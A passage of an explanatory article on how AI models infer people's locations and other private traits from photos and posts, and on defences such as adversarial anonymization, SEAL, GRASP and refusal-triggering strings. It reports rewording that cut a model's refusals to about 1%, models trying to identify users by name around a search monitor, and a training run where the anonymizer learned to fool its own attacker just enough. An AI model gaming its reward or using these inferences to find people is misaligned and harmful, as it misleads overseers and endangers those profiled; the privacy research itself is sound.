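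A guess counted as precise if it was within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the right place, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define "precise geolocation". The seven models that reason at length before answering made a precise first guess 11.61% of the time on average, compared with 6.01% for the people tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 19.73%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 17.40%.

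The average is low partly because some models rarely gave an address, and the researchers counted non-answers as misses. Claude Sonnet 4, in its reasoning mode, answered for only 9.5% of the photos and scored 3.30%. GPT-4o, which isn't one of the seven, answered for 13% of the photos, and nearly half of those answers were precise, though it may have answered mainly when the photo was easy. So a model can score low in this test because it is bad at geolocation, or because it is good at geolocation but seldom answers.

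A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which in a city can contain more than a thousand homes, so a guess that is precise in the legal sense may not identify an address. It still removes most of the uncertainty, and if the photo shows the front of the house, far fewer homes will match.

Photos of homes were harder to locate than photos of people in public places. Accuracy on the first guess was about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of a home or its immediate surroundings with no identifiable person, and nearly 3 points lower still for pictures that showed both a home and a person. Models from 2025 did worst on photos where the clues appeared in reflections on cars or glass, with 3.54% of first guesses (about one in 28) within the limit. Luo and colleagues included these photos because of a 2019 case in which a stalker found a Japanese singer's address from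 a reflection in her eyes.

### Accuracy depends on the region

California is densely built and heavily photographed, so results from there may not apply elsewhere. Haas and colleagues divided their Street View locations into five groups by population density. In the most densely populated fifth, their system's median error was under 10 km, compared with 44 km overall. Cities have more signs and distinctive buildings, and models have probably been trained on more pictures of cities.

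Accuracy also varies within a single country. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested ten models on 1,080 street scenes from South Korea. The models placed 37% of urban scenes within 20 km of their true location, but only 14% of rural ones. Foreign-language text, mostly in the Latin alphabet, helped them more than Korean text (42% against 34%). Famous landmarks were easiest to locate to within a kilometre, while residential areas and natural scenery were hardest.

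Many wrong answers placed street photos from smaller cities in Seoul. A quarter of the photos came from Seoul, so a program that always answered with the city's centre would be right to within 20 km about a quarter of the time. The weakest models did little better, at 28%, and the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 42%. At 1 km, where always answering with central Seoul would rarely be right, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16%.

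Wang and colleagues also added captions to the photos. Vague captions, like those on an ordinary post about someone's day, helped some models and misled others. When a caption revealed the location or a nearby place, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses that were within 1 km rose from 16% to 56%. Much of that increase comes from reading what the caption says rather than from inference, but real posts often allow both.

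Researchers have only begun to measure these differences. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) calls geographic bias an underexplored problem and introduces three sets of photos that cover different regions and both urban and rural scenes. Mao and colleagues note that Street View coverage is scarce or absent in mainland China and in much of Russia and Africa. Their test and others based on Street View therefore provide little evidence of how well models would do there, and this gap is hard to fix.

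### Locating a writer from text

Anthropic also tested whether models could work out where people live from what they write. It used a public collection of tweets from 2010 and hid their location tags from the models. For each user, it found the small cluster of points with the most tweets and treated its centre as their home. This is a reasonable estimate, but for some people it could be a workplace. The models saw one week of posts from each of the 1,697 users with a clear enough home. They could also search the web, but a monitor blocked any search that contained a user's pseudonym or copied the wording of a post.

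| Model | Median error |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 26.4 km |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 31.0 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km |
| Always guessing New York City | 727 km |

An error of 20 or 30 km typically means the right metropolitan area but the wrong neighbourhood. The models' errors also differ much less for tweets than for photos. Kimi K3's median error was ten times Mythos Preview's for photos, but only about a third larger for tweets. Anthropic takes the smaller gap as a sign that many models now have the skills needed.

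At least one of the six models placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of their estimated home. Anthropic looked at what had given them away:

- 95 users (70%) had mentioned things such as a university hall, a named venue, a street or a ZIP code.
- 17 users (13%) had revealed their location through dialect, slang, local television and radio, transit lines, events or sports teams.
- 23 users (17%) were mostly lucky guesses, where a model chose the centre of a city and the user happened to live near it.

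Without the lucky guesses, 112 users remain, or 6.6% of the total. This figure overstates what one model can do, because it combines the successes of six models. Someone using all six would get several different answers for many users and wouldn't know which to believe. Most of the 112 users had also come close to stating where they lived. Only the 17 resemble the hook-turn example, in which the writer never names a place.

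The tweets had been public for 16 years, so Anthropic checked whether the models remembered them. It gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where they lived. The models' median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York for the same users. This is good evidence that the models had not memorized which pseudonyms went with which places. The text of a tweet might still trigger a memory that the pseudonym alone does not, although the anonymous labels would make such a memory less likely to include a location.

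Anthropic suspects that the models could locate people more accurately without its restrictions on searching. The models regularly tried to find users' homes by identifying the users by name, but this didn't always bring them close. For example, one user's memorial post for their grandmother included her surname. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview both searched for the surname or for genealogy records, which led them to the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were 87 to 95 km from the user's estimated home.

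## Which protections work against these inferences?

The simplest protection is to delete names, places and other identifiers before anyone else sees a text. Staab and colleagues tested this on the Reddit profiles in their study with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service. The tool finds words in set categories, such as places, organizations, dates, ages and types of person ("husband"), and the researchers replaced each one with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. The table shows the results by hardness for the five attributes the tool covers: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

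| Hardness | Accuracy on the original text | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

At hardness 1 the writer practically states the fact, so the tool can find the statement and delete it. Indirect clues are mostly ordinary words. The hook-turn comment, for example, contains no place, name or date for such a tool to remove. Hardness 4 is an exception because many of its clues are names that a person would have to look up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool recognizes names. The result for hardness 5 is weak evidence by itself. Its percentages are consistent with a set of only 13 labels, which would mean that GPT-4 went from nine correct answers to eight.

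Blanking out words can also leave enough context for a model to fill them in. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented comment by a 45-year-old who compares her younger self to a less talented Madonna. The Azure tool blanked out the singer's name, but GPT-4 still named Madonna when explaining its guess at the writer's age. The tool had also left in mentions of shoulder pads and neon windbreakers, and GPT-4's three guesses were 41, 43 and 45.

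### Rewriting with a model that plays the attacker

The same study proposes adversarial anonymization, which uses an attacker and an editor. These can be two models or one model in both roles. The attacker reads the text, guesses the chosen attributes and explains which clues it used. The editor uses those explanations to rewrite the relevant passages, with instructions to make details more general and never to invent new ones. For example, it may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I". The process repeats on each new version until the attacker can infer nothing more or a fixed number of rounds is reached.

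The comment about the 1980s went through three rounds:

| Version | Clues to age still in the text | GPT-4's three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "'98 graduation", Spice Girls, Madonna, "late 80s", windbreakers, shoulder pads | 43, 44, 45 |
| After round 1 | Spice Girls, windbreakers, shoulder pads | 38, 40, 42 |
| After round 2 | Windbreakers, shoulder pads | 42, 45, 48 |
| After round 3 | Only a vague memory of school fashions | 28, 32, 35 |

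The second round removed the mention of the Spice Girls, but the age guesses got closer to the truth because the clothes alone pointed to the right decade. Stopping after two rounds would have made the comment much vaguer while giving the writer's age almost no protection.

On 426 real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original text and 66.3% after the Azure tool had anonymized it. Adversarial anonymization with GPT-4 lowered the share to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. The attacker's explanations made a large difference, as five rounds of GPT-4 rewriting without them gave less protection than two rounds with them.

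Some of the remaining 41.6% accuracy is guesswork, because more than a quarter of the labels were for sex, which a model can get right about half the time with no evidence. For location, the method removes the more dangerous information first, since a city narrows the search for a person far more than a country does. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got the country right for 46.1% of the labels that named only a country, but it got only 1.3% of the city labels right, compared with 24.6% after the Azure tool.

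People also preferred the rewritten text. Staab and colleagues asked 50 participants to rate 200 anonymized versions of synthetic comments, half from each method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewritten comments scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping their meaning, while the Azure versions scored 0.38 and 0.47. However, the rewritten comments' score for meaning fell with each round, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third.

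The main weakness is that these results depend on the attacker. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus mostly agreed with GPT-4 about how much the rewritten text gave away, though GPT-4 overestimated its own protection by about 4 points in the last round. All three models date from 2023 or 2024. A post can stay online for many years, so it also has to withstand models released after its author rewrote it. The researchers acknowledge that their method offers no guarantee against a stronger attacker, or against one who already knows something about the writer.

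### Small local models, and what happens to the meaning

Adversarial anonymization with GPT-4 requires the writer to send the private text to OpenAI. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, address this with SEAL, a version that runs on the user's own computer. They recorded each step as GPT-4o anonymized synthetic comments from the SynthPAI benchmark over several rounds. They then used those records to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite a text, try to infer private attributes from its own rewrite, and judge how much meaning was left. On comments from people not included in the training data, SEAL reduced the attacker's accuracy from 62.5% to 26.3% in three rounds, while GPT-4o reduced it only to 43.4%.

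SEAL was less effective on 500 harder texts whose clues lay in the context rather than in particular words. It reduced the attacker's accuracy on these texts from 84.6% to 50.5%.

SEAL learned by imitating good rewrites. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) instead train a small model by trial and error. The model writes eight versions of each comment, and a fixed copy of it tries to guess the writer's private attributes from each version. A version earns a higher reward if the copy makes fewer guesses or is less sure of them. It fails outright if it loses too much meaning, or if it is less than half or more than twice the original length. Without the length limit, the model learned to write nearly empty comments, since these reveal nothing.

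When the reward penalized only the attacker's correct guesses, the anonymizing model learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead the attacker it was training against. A stronger model could still use them to infer the attribute. The reward therefore penalizes every confident guess, right or wrong, which pushes the anonymizing model to remove the clues.

They compared several methods on SynthPAI comments, using GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, both as the attacker and as the judge of meaning:

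| Method | Attributes inferred correctly | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Azure tool | 61.0% | 0.94 |
| Adversarial anonymization with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| SEAL, most private round | 24.4% | 0.47 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private round | 19.5% | 0.42 |

The Azure tool gave almost no protection here, probably because the simulated writers had instructions not to state their attributes outright. Among the other methods, those that protected privacy better mostly kept less of the meaning. GRASP offers a better tradeoff than SEAL, since its best-balanced round is nearly as private as SEAL's most private one and keeps more of the meaning. But nothing in the table both reduces the attacker's accuracy below 30% and keeps two thirds of the meaning.

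One of the study's examples shows what a low score for meaning involves. The original comment, "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", suggests a low income. After five rounds, SEAL had turned it into "a significant amount of funds is being allocated to a particular area", which is barely intelligible. GRASP's final version was "It can be expensive to find a place to live." Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rightly describe this as natural and coherent, but it replaces the writer's complaint about their own budget with a truism about housing. Readability scores do not detect this kind of loss, and GRASP's most private versions still scored 0.98.

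GRASP's protection also varies by attribute. In its most private round, the attacker's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 5.0% for location and from 57.8% to 8.3% for occupation, but only from 56.1% to 53.6% for income. The attacker may have largely been guessing the most common income brackets from the start, which rewriting can't prevent. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested only the benchmark's eight attributes, which don't include health or political views.

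These tests of small models also treat each comment separately. But people often give away the same fact several times, as Khan and colleagues found when they deleted the most revealing posts from real Reddit histories. Anonymizing a new comment therefore does little to protect someone whose older comments are still online.

### Making the attacker's model refuse

Rewriting a post still leaves the attacker with text to analyse. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a short string of characters that makes a model decline to profile the post's author. A program finds the string by swapping in random pieces of text and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "I cannot".

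On small open-weight models, the string alone cut accuracy from 53.7% to 1.7% for Llama 2 7B and from 57.1% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of zero somewhat overstates the protection, because the test counts every refusal as a failure for the attacker. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, the success rate is about 13% to 18%, depending on the model.

It is less clear whether the defence works on models it was not optimized for. Yan and colleagues optimized one string on three Llama models together, then tested it on two newer ones not used in the search. Accuracy fell from 54.1% to zero on one and from 33.1% to 6.9% on the other. This is encouraging, but all five models belong to the same family. Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, tends to name an attribute even after it has begun to refuse, so the researchers had to search for a different kind of string, one that pushes the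 model towards a wrong answer. That string reduced accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

The search also needs the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, which the researchers could not get for GPT or Gemini models. For those models, they could only rewrite the text, using an improved form of adversarial anonymization. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.2% to 26.7%, about the same as the older method (25.7%), although the new version did better on SynthPAI.

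An attacker who suspects such a string can also clean up the text first. When GPT-4o did this, accuracy rose again to 23.6% for Llama 2 7B and 33.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, still well below the undefended level but no longer close to zero. Timing also favours the attacker, because the writer has to choose the string when posting, whereas the attacker can choose a model years later and needs only one that the string doesn't affect. Since the string comes from random substitutions, it may well look like gibberish to other people. The protected posts reportedly remain about 98% similar to the originals, but that figure measures overall meaning and doesn't show whether anyone would want to publish the result.

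### Photos

Deleting a photo's metadata is not enough, since the models in Anthropic's Flickr test worked from the picture alone. Hiding clues in the picture is difficult because each clue supports the others. Without the signposts, Radu Casapu could not have told Galicia from northern Portugal, but he would still have narrowed his search to a small corner of Europe.

The photo's owner also has to notice the clue. In an example from Tömekçe and colleagues, GPT-4V picked out a document in a photo of a kitchen. The document was too small to read, but enlarging it revealed a Colorado tax form. The researchers suggest adapting adversarial anonymization to images, with a vision-language model finding the revealing objects and an image editor obscuring them. They did not build such a system, and it would probably face the same conflict between privacy and meaning as rewriting text does. An editor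 can blur a tax form without spoiling a picture of a kitchen, but if the kitchen itself is the clue to someone's income, hiding it would remove most of the picture.

### What providers can do

Companies can train their models to refuse requests to infer private attributes. In the first Reddit study, Meta's Llama 2 refused none of the requests, Anthropic's Claude refused 2.8%, and Google's PaLM 2 refused the most, at 10.7%. Many of PaLM 2's refusals were for comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, and may have come from a safety filter unrelated to privacy.

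Refusals were more common for photos. GPT-4V declined 54.5% of plain questions about a person's attributes. Tömekçe and colleagues found that rewording the request cut refusals to 1.2% or less. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current safeguards. They still show that a refusal rate measured with plain questions can greatly overstate the protection against someone determined to get an answer.

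Better refusals and other provider safeguards can make misuse less convenient and deter casual users, but people could still use open-weight models to make these inferences. The best of them beat Google's Gemini-Pro in the photo study, and more recently Kimi K3 came close to Anthropic's Opus 5 at placing photos within a kilometre.

Refusing every request would also block legitimate uses. Journalists at Bellingcat and elsewhere need to know where a photo was taken to check whether it shows what its publisher claims, and adversarial anonymization requires a model to infer private attributes. Someone checking their own draft for clues sends much the same request as someone profiling a stranger, so a provider can't tell them apart from the text. The scale of use is a better signal, because a person checking their own posts has one history to examine, while someone profiling a forum has thousands.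 A provider could watch for bulk requests and allow single ones, but this wouldn't protect a person whose stalker is interested only in them.

### What the law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Staab and colleagues point out that this explicitly includes location data and facts about a person's economic, cultural or social identity. An inferred home city or income therefore counts as personal data if the person is identifiable, even if they never stated it.

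Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled that publishing information that can indirectly reveal a sensitive trait counts as processing sensitive data. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required certain people in publicly funded posts to declare their private interests, parts of which were published online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader might deduce the person's sexual orientation.

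By the same reasoning, an assistant's request for a refrigerator for medical supplies could count as health data. The ruling gives less protection to the attributes in most of the tests. Article 9 does not cover age, income or home address, however precisely a model infers them, although a place of birth may reveal ethnic origin, which it does cover.

Legal protection also depends on when the writer of a pseudonymous post counts as "identifiable". In September 2025, in case C-413/23 P, the Court of Justice confirmed that pseudonymized data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends on whether the holder has means of identifying the person that they are reasonably likely to use. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. Critics can fairly worry that this would remove some data from the law's protection, but cheap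 re-identification makes more data count as personal, because the test considers the cost and time needed to identify someone. The agent that Lermen and colleagues built identified Hacker News users for a few dollars each.

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other data to build a profile of a consumer. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the underlying facts came from public sources. The act also treats precise geolocation as sensitive, but defines it as data "derived from a device". That clearly covers a phone's GPS signal, but it is less clear whether it covers a location that a model infers from the trees and signposts in a photo.

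Both laws mainly regulate organizations. California's act applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, and the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. Someone who uses a downloaded model to find a former partner's new home may be committing a crime such as stalking, but data-protection authorities are unlikely to learn of it before the harm is done.
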